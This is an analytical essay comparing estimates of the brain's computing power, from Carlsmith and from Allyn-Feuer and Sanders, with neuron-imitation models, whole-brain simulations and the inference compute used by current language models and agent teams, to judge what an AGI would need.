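Turning this into a limit on floating-point operations requires assuming that a computer needs at most one operation for each bit the brain erases. That seems generous, because a single floating-point operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. But no law of physics guarantees it, and some chemical processes that use very little of the brain's energy might take an enormous amount of arithmetic to reproduce. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this kind of limit, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

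The brain probably works far below the limit. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing the limit of 7 × 10^21 by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second. The resemblance to the mechanistic range may be partly luck, because a bit is not a floating-point operation. Still, this estimate suggests that the brain's energy use is no reason to expect a requirement near 10^21.

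### Converting communication into arithmetic

The communication method uses AI Impacts' estimate of how fast the brain moves signals, 18 trillion to 640 trillion traversed edges per second. In a small sample of computers, AI Impacts found that a machine traversed about 1.7 billion edges per second for every trillion floating-point operations per second it could perform. A computer with that ratio and the brain's communication speed would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

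The conversion is valid only if brains and computers have a similar ratio of communication to arithmetic. There is little reason to expect this, because moving data takes a computer a lot of time and energy, while a brain stores information in the same synapses that process it. Carlsmith did not check the estimate and includes it mainly to encourage further work.

### What would be enough

Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance at tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15, or one petaflop, is enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. These estimates assume the right software.

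These are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the brain to a brick bridge over a river. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to span the river, but a better design might need far fewer.

He also warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he talked to may have been more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

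Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe his findings differently. They write that his four methods "converge on a broad range" of about 10^15 to 10^21, and they place their own estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 near the top of it. He does give both figures, but he thinks 10^15 is probably enough and is more than 90% confident that no more than 10^21 is required. The range between them therefore covers the less likely cases in which 10^15 is not enough.

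Their estimate is high but not unusual compared with a range of 10^15 to 10^21, but it is 1,000 to 10,000 times above the top of the 10^13 to 10^17 range that Carlsmith finds plausible. They therefore have to show that he is wrong about how neurons work, and part of their argument concerns when neurons compute.

### Whether neurons compute between spikes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply by 100 because, they say, Carlsmith and Cotra count computation only when neurons fire. But Carlsmith also counts computation in silent neurons. He calculates synapse operations per spike and neuron operations per time step, so in Izhikevich's model a neuron takes 13 operations every millisecond whether or not it fires.

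This makes less difference than one might expect. The brain has at least 1,000 synapses for every neuron, so updating every neuron 1,000 times a second takes about as much work as updating every synapse once.

Cotra's figure, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe it, does leave out the neurons' decisions about whether to fire. The missing part is easy to add:

- synapses: 10^15 × 1 spike per second × 1 operation = 10^15 operations per second;
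- neurons: 10^11 × 1,000 steps per second × 13 operations = 1.3 × 10^15 operations per second.

The correction slightly more than doubles the estimate, to 2.3 × 10^15. Using the Hodgkin–Huxley model would raise it about a hundredfold, but that increase comes mostly from the complexity of the neuron, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have already accounted for by multiplying by 1,000.

In the simplest models, a computer needs to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, because a synapse without a spike adds zero to the receiving neuron's total. Multiplying by 100 would make sense if the computer had to recalculate every synapse 100 times a second. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues built a large simulation of the cortex in 2009 that updated neurons at every step and synapses only when spikes reached them.

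More complicated synapses might need constant updating, especially if their internal chemistry matters for learning. At 1,000 steps a second and one operation per step, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. Carlsmith lists this among the main ways his range could be too low.

Their comparison with counting the 1s in a computer file also supports a smaller correction. Suppose a synapse could receive a spike in any of 100 time slots each second and receives one on average. By the standard formula for information, it receives about 8 bits a second. That is more than the 1 bit a second from counting spikes, but far less than the 100 from counting time slots.

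AI chips multiply large blocks of numbers at once, including the zeros, so an ordinary chip might do the arithmetic for silent synapses anyway. This can bring back the factor of 100, but it would be low utilisation, which is already counted separately in the cost formula.

The case for multiplying by 100 is therefore weak. Without that factor, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate for the brain would be 10^18 to 10^19 operations per second, and any excess over Cotra's figures would depend on the complexity of neurons.

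### The case for 10^14 as an upper bound

Some people think even one petaflop is more than an AGI would need. An AI researcher argued in 2023 that 10^14 operations per second, a tenth of a petaflop, is a safe upper bound.

This estimate uses the lower half of Carlsmith's input ranges. The large neurons of the cortex have thousands of synapses each, but many other neurons have far fewer, so 10^14 is a better guess than 10^15 for the total number of synapses. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and each spike takes one operation, the brain needs 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second.

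The researcher then argued that an AGI would not have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. A program that ran the brain's learning methods directly might similarly need 100 times less computation than one that simulated neurons. The researcher gave no justification for that number, so it is better to treat it as a safety margin than as an estimate.

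NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second. The researcher gave a 75% chance that, after a few years of work to make the algorithm efficient, one such card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

Readers raised several objections:

- The card reaches its full speed only on dense blocks of numbers, and most possible connections between neurons don't exist. One reader estimated that running a brain-like network on such hardware would take about 10^17 operations per second, because most of the arithmetic would involve zeros.
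- The card can fetch about 10^12 bytes a second from memory. If every operation needed its own byte, 10^14 operations per second would take 100 cards.
- At one byte per synapse, even a modest count of 68 trillion synapses would fill 68 terabytes. The card has 24 gigabytes.

The researcher replied that an AGI would not need to copy the brain's wiring, and that everything an adult has learned might fit into 10 gigabytes. The card could read that much data 100 times a second. A reader answered that compactly stored information usually takes more computation to use, so one can't assume both a small memory and a small amount of arithmetic.

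The researcher later corrected the memory estimate, setting a new limit of 100 gigabytes. Kim Peek, an American famous for his memory, reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take up about 3 gigabytes as compressed text, or perhaps much more. The researcher also admitted confusing the useful knowledge in a memory with the capacity it needs for learning, but kept the 75% estimate.

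A hundred gigabytes would not fit in the card's memory, and even if it did, the card could read through that much data only ten times a second. This correction does not affect the estimate of 10^14 operations per second, but it makes a single gaming card look inadequate.

### What forecasters expected

Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, asked its users how much computing power a human-level AGI would need five years after its first demonstration. In early 2023, the median answer from 108 forecasters was 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or 300 petaflops.

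One forecaster defended high figures with Landauer's principle, arguing that evolution had probably brought the brain to within about a factor of a hundred of the physical limit. That would imply nearly 10^20 operations per second. But the brain spends much of its energy on things other than computing. Sending a spike along a nerve fibre, for example, uses energy along the whole path but only moves information.

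The forecasters may also have been thinking of a system less efficient than a brain, such as a very large language model that might pass a test of human-level ability by doing far more arithmetic than a person's brain does. Their median is three times the top of Carlsmith's plausible range and about one three-hundredth of the lowest figure that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for the brain.

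## Experiments on single neurons and whole-brain simulations

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the brain's computing power by 1,000 mainly because an artificial network needed about 1,000 units to imitate one neuron. That step combines three separate questions: how complex a neuron is, how many operations a computer needs to reproduce its output, and how much of that output matters for intelligence. A complex neuron may take few operations to imitate, and much of the output that an accurate imitation reproduces may not matter for intelligence.

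### Imitating one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London worked with a simulated neuron. (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mistakenly describe the data as in vitro, which would mean recordings from living tissue in a dish.) The simulation, which Segev and four other researchers published in 2011, represents a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex. It divides the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive the neuron's inputs, into many small compartments and solves thousands of equations to track the voltage in each.

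Beniaguev and colleagues sent random spikes into the simulated pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to predict, for every millisecond, its voltage and whether it would fire. They first tested the method on a much simpler model, which only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate it. The pyramidal neuron needed seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in total, which is roughly the 1,000 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use.

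The network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. For spikes, it had an AUC of 0.9911, where AUC is the chance that a network gives a higher spike probability to a millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. At the threshold Beniaguev and colleagues chose, the network raised a false alarm in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds. Because the neuron fired only about once a second, that is about two false alarms for every real spike, though some of them may have been real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

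Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. Their current lasts for tens of milliseconds, and it depends on the local voltage, so active synapses close together affect one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did equally well.

The number of units doesn't determine the amount of arithmetic, because each unit has many connections. Carlsmith worked out the arithmetic from the network's published code:

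- the first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 units, which takes 5.7 million multiplications;
- the other six layers together take 3.4 million;
- the total is about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, every millisecond.

That comes to 2 × 10^10 operations per second for one neuron, and 2 × 10^21 for a brain of 10^11 neurons. At $2.50 per petaflop-hour, simulating the brain would cost $5 million an hour.

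### The same neuron with far less arithmetic

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound. They wrote that a much smaller network might perform as well, and they released their data so that others could look for one.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) introduces the ELM neuron, a model with about 20 memory units whose contents fade at different speeds. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memory based on its current contents and the incoming signals. The seven-layer network has no such memory, so it has to process a long stretch of past inputs at every step.

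A second version, the Branch-ELM, copies the layout of the dendrites. It adds up the inputs on each stretch of branch and passes 45 totals to the small network instead of 1,278 separate inputs. This works only if each total combines inputs from neighbouring synapses. When Spieler and colleagues scrambled the order of the inputs, accuracy fell.

The table compares models trained on the same data. The last two columns are based on the assumption that each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, which matches Carlsmith's count for the seven-layer network. They exclude smaller computations, such as updating the fading signals at the synapses.

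| Model of the neuron | Parameters | Spike score (AUC) | Operations per second, 10^11 neurons | Cost per hour at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^21 | $5 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^19 | $130,000 |
| ELM | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1 × 10^19 | $27,000 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | about 0.992 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $4,000 |
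| Smallest accurate Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^18 | $2,700 |
| Simple threshold neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10^17 | $640 |

The Branch-ELM is about 1,200 times smaller than the seven-layer network and predicts the neuron's output at least as well. It still needs 10 to 20 memory units, far more than most simple neuron models have, and its accuracy dropped sharply when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer. The simple threshold neuron fits much worse than any of the other models. Beniaguev and colleagues were therefore right that a cortical neuron does more than add up its inputs, but reproducing it takes far less arithmetic than their network uses.

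### What is left of the factor of 1,000

The reduction in the factor depends on the comparison. If both models update everything once a millisecond, the Branch-ELM needs about six times as much arithmetic as the simple threshold neuron. The seven-layer network needs nearly 8,000 times as much.

A factor of six is consistent with an argument that Carlsmith attributes to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dendrites form a tree, so the number of places where they can do something more complicated than addition can't exceed the number of inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a simple neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 operations per step. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own non-linear function, raises this to only 1,120. On the same assumptions, the largest possible increase is about elevenfold.

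A simple neuron model can ignore its silent synapses, which keeps Cotra's estimate for the brain at 10^15 operations per second. The Branch-ELM can skip them too, but it has to run its small network at every step. About 4,500 of its 8,104 parameters are synapse strengths, so skipping the silent ones would only reduce its total from 1.6 × 10^18 to about 7 × 10^17. Carlsmith warned that dendrites could raise a spike-based estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in this way.

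Without that saving, the Branch-ELM's total is 1,600 times Cotra's 10^15. Because the model runs every millisecond, the total covers timing as well as complexity, so it replaces both adjustments that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made, which together multiply Cotra's estimate by 100,000. This reduces their estimate for the brain by a factor of about 60, and the cost on H100s falls from $250,000–$2.5 million an hour to about $4,000–$40,000.

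Even that estimate is probably too high for most of the brain, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. The cortex has only about 20 billion neurons, and most neurons outside it are small cells with far fewer inputs. Counting only the cortex at the Branch-ELM's rate gives 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or about $800 an hour.

Human neurons may take more computation to simulate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares models of one human and one rat neuron from the upper layers of the cortex. Artificial networks predicted the human neuron less accurately at every network depth, which the paper attributes to its larger dendrites and stronger NMDA effects. However, the comparison uses the same kind of network that overstated the computation needed for the rat neuron by a factor of about 1,000, so it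 doesn't show how many more operations a human neuron requires. None of these figures includes the computation needed for learning.

### How much of a neuron's output matters

An accurate imitation reproduces spikes to the millisecond, but thinking may not require that precision. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses the exact timing of spikes or only their average rate. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many cases but not all. In one large simulation, adding a single spike changed the whole pattern of firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts the timing of spikes, so they probably don't depend on every spike arriving exactly on time.

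Small circuits whose jobs are known also suggest that much of neurons' biological detail is unnecessary. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit and found that very different settings produced similar rhythms. The complicated electrical behaviour of one neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to calculate a logarithm, a sum and a product, which a program could do directly. Carlsmith notes that such successes may be unrepresentative, since researchers hear less about circuits that nobody has managed to simplify. Eve Marder, an expert on the stomach circuit, told him that most models fail to reproduce its smooth changes from one mode to another.

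There is also evidence that complicated neurons are useful. Spieler and colleagues gave their models pairs of spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and trained them to output the sum. ELM neurons did well, while a network of 500 simple spiking neurons did badly at every time resolution tested. A harder test required models to process a picture pixel by pixel and decide whether a path joined two dots. An ELM neuron reached 77%, and a standard transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, failed completely. But S4 and Mega, two networks that stack simpler units in layers, reached 88% and 98% with about six times as many parameters. At least on this task, more layers could replace complicated neurons.

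The ELM neurons in these tests were larger than the ones that imitate a rat neuron, and Spieler and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about what a real neuron can learn. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of ELM neurons to vary the complexity of each neuron and the number of neurons separately. This is more relevant to a cost estimate, because it can show when a few complex neurons can replace many simple ones.

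Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a real cortical neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success in this direct test would be strong evidence for high estimates of the brain's computation. Without it, the size of the network needed to predict a neuron is weak evidence of what the neuron can do. Carlsmith compares this to predicting a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does.

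### Simulations of whole brains

Researchers have also built simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, which shows what hardware a copy would need in practice. Lu and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe one in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). They used brain scans and general biological constraints to set up a network of spiking neurons that reproduces the resting brain and some of its activity.

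A team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre was preparing in early 2026 to simulate a network the size of the human cortex, according to *We're about to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer*. The team had shown in late 2025 that its model could scale up to JUPITER, an exascale computer, meaning it can perform at least 10^18 64-bit operations per second, or 1,000 petaflops.

A third project simulated a much smaller brain region in far more detail. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports on a model of the whole mouse cortex that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the voltage and ion flow in each, as the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains.

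| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Human cortex, Jülich (in preparation) | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER, thousands of GPUs |
| Mouse cortex, in detail | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, about 400 petaflops |

The human-scale simulations need surprisingly little arithmetic. Suppose each of Lu's 86 billion neurons takes 13 operations every millisecond, as in Izhikevich's model, and each synapse carries one spike a second, at one operation per spike. The network would need about 1.2 petaflops to run in real time, slightly more than the dense 16-bit peak of one H100. Lu and colleagues used 14,012 GPUs. At the H100 price of $2.50 an hour, that many chips would cost $35,000 an hour. If the simulation ran ten times slower than a real brain, an hour of simulated brain activity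 would cost $350,000.

Memory and communication account for much of the difference. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) concludes that memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than processing speed, are now the main limits on simulations of mammalian brains. At one byte per synapse, the Jülich network's 100 trillion synapses fill 100 terabytes, which takes 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Renting them costs about $3,100 an hour, while the arithmetic alone would cost about $1 on the same assumptions as before. Several copies of the brain could share the stored synapses only if the copies didn't learn, because learning changes the synapses.

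A less compact description needs far more memory. Izhikevich calculated that the synapses in one of his brain simulations would fill 10,000 terabytes, the memory of 125,000 H100s. He didn't have that much, so his program recomputed the brain's wiring at every time step, which took extra arithmetic but avoided storing it.

Simulations with greater biological detail again require a lot of arithmetic. If the mouse simulation used all of Fugaku, about 4 × 10^10 operations per second were available for each neuron, twice what the seven-layer network needs. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 3.4 × 10^21 operations per second, or more if the mouse simulation ran slower than real time. Fugaku cost about $1 billion, including development. Spread over five years, that is about $23,000 an hour before electricity to simulate the cortex of a resting mouse.

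### Why a copy is not a minimum for AGI

These costs cover running a model of a brain's activity. No simulation of this size has done a person's work, so the costs don't show that $35,000 an hour is enough to buy human-level intelligence. Simulations may lack the necessary information about the brain, because measurements that link structure to activity in the same individual are rare. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of the worm's behaviour, although the worm has only 302 neurons. Computing power was not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models reproduce particular behaviours of the worm.

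Copying a particular person's brain would also require a map of its connections. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent work on young zebrafish at roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and large mammalian neurons are harder to map. Mapping is a cost of creating the copy, so it doesn't belong in the hourly cost of running it.

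Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs by the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. An AGI only has to produce work of the same quality, by whatever method is cheapest, so it needs neither a map of the brain nor a match to its activity. Switching from the seven-layer network to the Branch-ELM gave a thousandfold saving by calculating the same output in a better way. A designer who doesn't have to reproduce a neuron's output has many more ways to save.

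## Computing power that existing AI systems use

Language models already do some of the work that employers pay people for, and nobody designed them to reproduce a neuron. The computing power they use is therefore evidence about what an AGI might need. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so one running copy of a model needs a useful speed of about

**2 × active parameters × tokens per second**

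DeepSeek V3 stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*. At 100 tokens (about 75 words) a second, it needs

2 × 37 billion × 100 = 7.4 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.0074 petaflops.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' lower figure for a brain, 10^20 operations per second, is 13.5 million times as high.

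Some newer open models are larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, heads the list in Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a comparison of large models whose parameters anyone can download. It has 104 billion active parameters, the same number Forkast gives for Kimi K3, released in July 2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Petaflops at 100 tokens a second |
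|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 0.021 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 0.0080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.0074 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 0.0032 |

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier tokens in its context (the text it is working on). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts attention separately because the work per token grows in proportion to the length of the context. In its example, attention takes roughly 30% of the arithmetic time for an 8,000-token prompt. At several times that length, attention takes more time than the arithmetic that uses the model's parameters.

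Some models also use some of their parameters more than once per token. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in November 2026, runs a group of its layers several times for each token (Willison, 2026). If a model ran half of its active parameters four times and the other half once, it would need 2.5 times as many operations as the formula gives.

### Why the hardware has to be larger

A machine has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory, including those it isn't using for the current token. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes 18 H100s. Together, those chips have a peak of about 18 petaflops for dense 16-bit arithmetic, about 860 times what one copy of the model needs at 100 tokens a second. Serving a single user this way would leave nearly all of that computing power unused.

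Epoch AI calculates how far sharing a machine among many users helps, using the example of Kimi K2.6. This model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. It runs on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips with a combined peak of 720 petaflops at 4 bits. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token reply. To serve one batch of users, the rack has to do three things:

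- fetch the parameters from memory once for every token of the reply, which takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many users there are;
- fetch each user's stored context, which takes another 0.5 milliseconds per user;
- do the arithmetic for the prompts and replies, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user and can overlap with the fetching.

With ten users, the rack spends 873 milliseconds fetching data and 15 milliseconds calculating, so its arithmetic units are idle about 98% of the time. With about 870 users, fetching and calculating take equally long, and adding more users no longer raises the rack's total output. With 25,000-token prompts, the rack reaches that point at about 130 users.

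Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model, which achieved about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed. Allowing for these lower speeds cut the rack's estimated output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Both estimates include the speedup from a common technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once.

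Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens per second all the GB200 and newer GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could generate. Their combined 4-bit peak is about 42 million petaflops. Dividing that peak by the tokens per second and multiplying by 35 gives the peak computing power needed to run one copy of Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI allows.

| Prompt length, for a 1,000-token reply | Output of all racks, tokens per second | Peak petaflops per copy | Multiple of the simple formula |
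|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 0.07 | 33 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 0.25 | 110 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 2.9 | 1,300 |

Most of the increase comes from processing the prompt. With a 128,000-token prompt, the model processes 128 input tokens for every token it generates, and attention increases the computation each input token requires.

AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) can avoid much of this work by storing what they have already read. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites agents that each read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 during eight hours of AI research tasks. Kimi K2.6 would need an average of 0.066 petaflops to process all of those tokens from scratch, before counting attention. Writing the output alone would need 0.0011 petaflops.

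Most of the text agents take in is text they have already processed. On one large platform, more than 85% of agent tokens came from stored context, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing that context saves arithmetic, but the machine has to keep it in memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that this can leave both a chip's arithmetic units and its memory connection underused, because the memory fills up before enough users can share the chip. Operators can move some of the context to slower memory but then have to fetch it back efficiently, a problem that SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes.

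Tests on real chips show the importance of memory and communication. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays coding sessions whose contexts grow beyond 100,000 tokens and measures how many agents a machine can serve at once. Running the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an older H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 has a peak of 15 petaflops at 4 bits, or 0.26 petaflops per agent. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, about 2 petaflops at 8 bits, or 1.4 petaflops per agent. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents with less than eight times the peak speed. NVIDIA partly credits the connections that let 72 chips share parameters and stored context.

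The world's total capacity shows the same effect. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the capacity of all AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their 8-bit arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity figure comes from a model of chip performance. When Epoch AI checked this model against Kimi K3 running on GB300s, the chips delivered about half the calculated output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

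Running a model faster also takes more hardware per token. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) considers a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 specialised chips that might exist in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times faster would cut total output from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, so each token would take about 15 times as much hardware.

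### Long reasoning, parallel attempts and teams

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This takes longer and raises the total number of operations for a task, but one copy still needs the same number of operations per second. Running several attempts at once raises both the total and the number of operations per second.

Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI's o3 used 33 million tokens on 100 visual puzzles from the ARC set in its low-compute mode and 5.7 billion in its high-compute mode. Each chain of reasoning was about 55,000 tokens long, which implies about six attempts per puzzle in the low mode and about 1,000 in the high.

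OpenAI has not published o3's size. If it had 37 billion active parameters, the requirement would be:

- in the low mode, 330,000 tokens in 1.3 minutes, or 0.3 petaflops;
- in the high mode, 57 million tokens in 13 minutes, or 5.4 petaflops.

The high mode used about 170 times as many tokens per puzzle but took ten times as long, so it used only 17 times as many tokens per second. Even so, 5.4 petaflops is more than 700 times what a single copy of a model that size would need to generate 100 tokens a second.

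Teams of agents multiply the requirement in a similar way. Kimi K2.6 can assign hundreds of agents to one task. Suppose that a team has 300 agents, each writing 35 tokens a second. The arithmetic for writing is

300 × 35 × 64 billion = 6.7 × 10^14 operations per second, or 0.67 petaflops.

The hardware requirement is larger and depends on how much the agents read. At the rates in the table above, the team would need 22 petaflops of peak speed if its agents read 8,000 new tokens for every 1,000 they wrote, and about 880 petaflops, more than a whole GB200 rack provides, if they read 128,000. If the agents stored their context and ran as efficiently as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in the AgentPerf test, the team would need about five GB300s, with a combined peak of 78 petaflops. The last figure is probably the most realistic, although a team that starts many agents at once needs spare capacity for the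 busiest moments.

The computing power this implies for an AGI depends on how much work the team does. If 300 agents together did one person's work at a person's pace, matching one person would take 78 petaflops. If they did the work of 50 people, it would take about 1.6 petaflops per person. Both figures are far below the 100,000 petaflops at the bottom of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range for the brain. Using that much computing power by writing alone would take about 45 million copies of Kimi K2.6.

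### Christiano's objection

In 2023, soon after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their paper, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether their estimate of the brain's computing power was a good guide to what AI needs. If it were, he argued, the AI systems of the time should have been far less capable than they were.

His first example was vision. By their estimate, reproducing the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computing power than any AI system had used. Yet AI matched people on a range of measurable perceptual tasks and was improving quickly on others.

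The results for movement were similar. Robot controllers with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons seemed about as capable as insects, although the estimate implied they would be less capable than a roundworm. Robots with conventional control programs, such as Boston Dynamics' robots, seemed to move better than small animals, while the programs used about one operation per second for each synapse in such an animal.

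Christiano also applied the estimate to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Dividing 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second among 10^11 neurons gives 10^9 to 10^10 operations per second for each neuron. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at ten tokens a second it uses 3.5 × 10^12 operations per second, equivalent to 350 to 3,500 neurons. Christiano put the figure at about 1,000 neurons and thought that anyone who had used this comparison to predict GPT-3's abilities would have been badly wrong.

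Christiano also doubted the biology, arguing that synapses may contain many proteins because they have many functions besides calculating. He knew of no useful computation that would need so much work inside each cell and so little communication between cells, and programmers rarely design anything like that.

His last argument was about energy. If each operation erases at least 16 bits, 10^20 operations per second would use about 5 watts even at the physical minimum, and 10^21 would use about 48 watts, more than twice the brain's total power. Sanders replied that an operation doesn't have to erase 16 bits, since a computer can multiply two numbers and keep enough information to reverse the step. This is correct in principle, so the energy argument makes the high estimate less plausible without ruling it out.

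Sanders replied mainly that Christiano had attributed views to the paper that its authors didn't hold. They didn't think that GPT-3 should behave like 1,000 neurons, that a useful AI had to simulate neurons precisely, or that AI couldn't become much better than the brain. Sanders said AI was already far better at some tasks.

Sanders agreed, however, that the paper had assumed about a million operations each time a signal crosses a synapse, and said he could easily be persuaded to lower that figure somewhat. A neuron's maximum firing rate overstates how much information it sends, and correcting for this might lower the estimate by a factor of ten. A smaller artificial network might imitate a neuron just as well. An artificial unit may also take many synapses to imitate, as well as the other way around. Sanders wrote that lowering the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage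 points to the 16% chance that running costs would fall far enough by 2043.

The smaller network does exist. It is the Branch-ELM, and using it lowers their estimate by a factor of about 60, within the range that Sanders considered.

Christiano also asks why, if it is wrong to infer that GPT-3 should behave like a tiny brain, it is reasonable to infer that automating a job takes roughly as much computing power as a large brain has. This question is harder to answer, because both inferences use the same conversion between brains and computers, in opposite directions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that an AGI has to handle every kind of task, including those at which brains are unusually efficient, so success at a few tasks proves little. That reply was reasonable in 2023 but has become weaker as models have learned to do more.

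At 100 tokens a second, GLM-5.3 does as much arithmetic as 800 to 8,000 neurons would on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate. Anthropic's security researchers, quoted by Willison, found that GLM-5.3 had crossed "a meaningful threshold" in advanced hacking tests where Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had never succeeded. Kimi K2.6, which needs slightly less arithmetic, can write, test and correct software for days at a time. Neither should be possible with the computing power of a few thousand neurons.

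The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, which may be several times larger than those with public sizes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so it would need 0.01 to 0.06 petaflops to produce 100 tokens a second. A model 100 times larger than the top of that range would need only 6 petaflops at the same speed.

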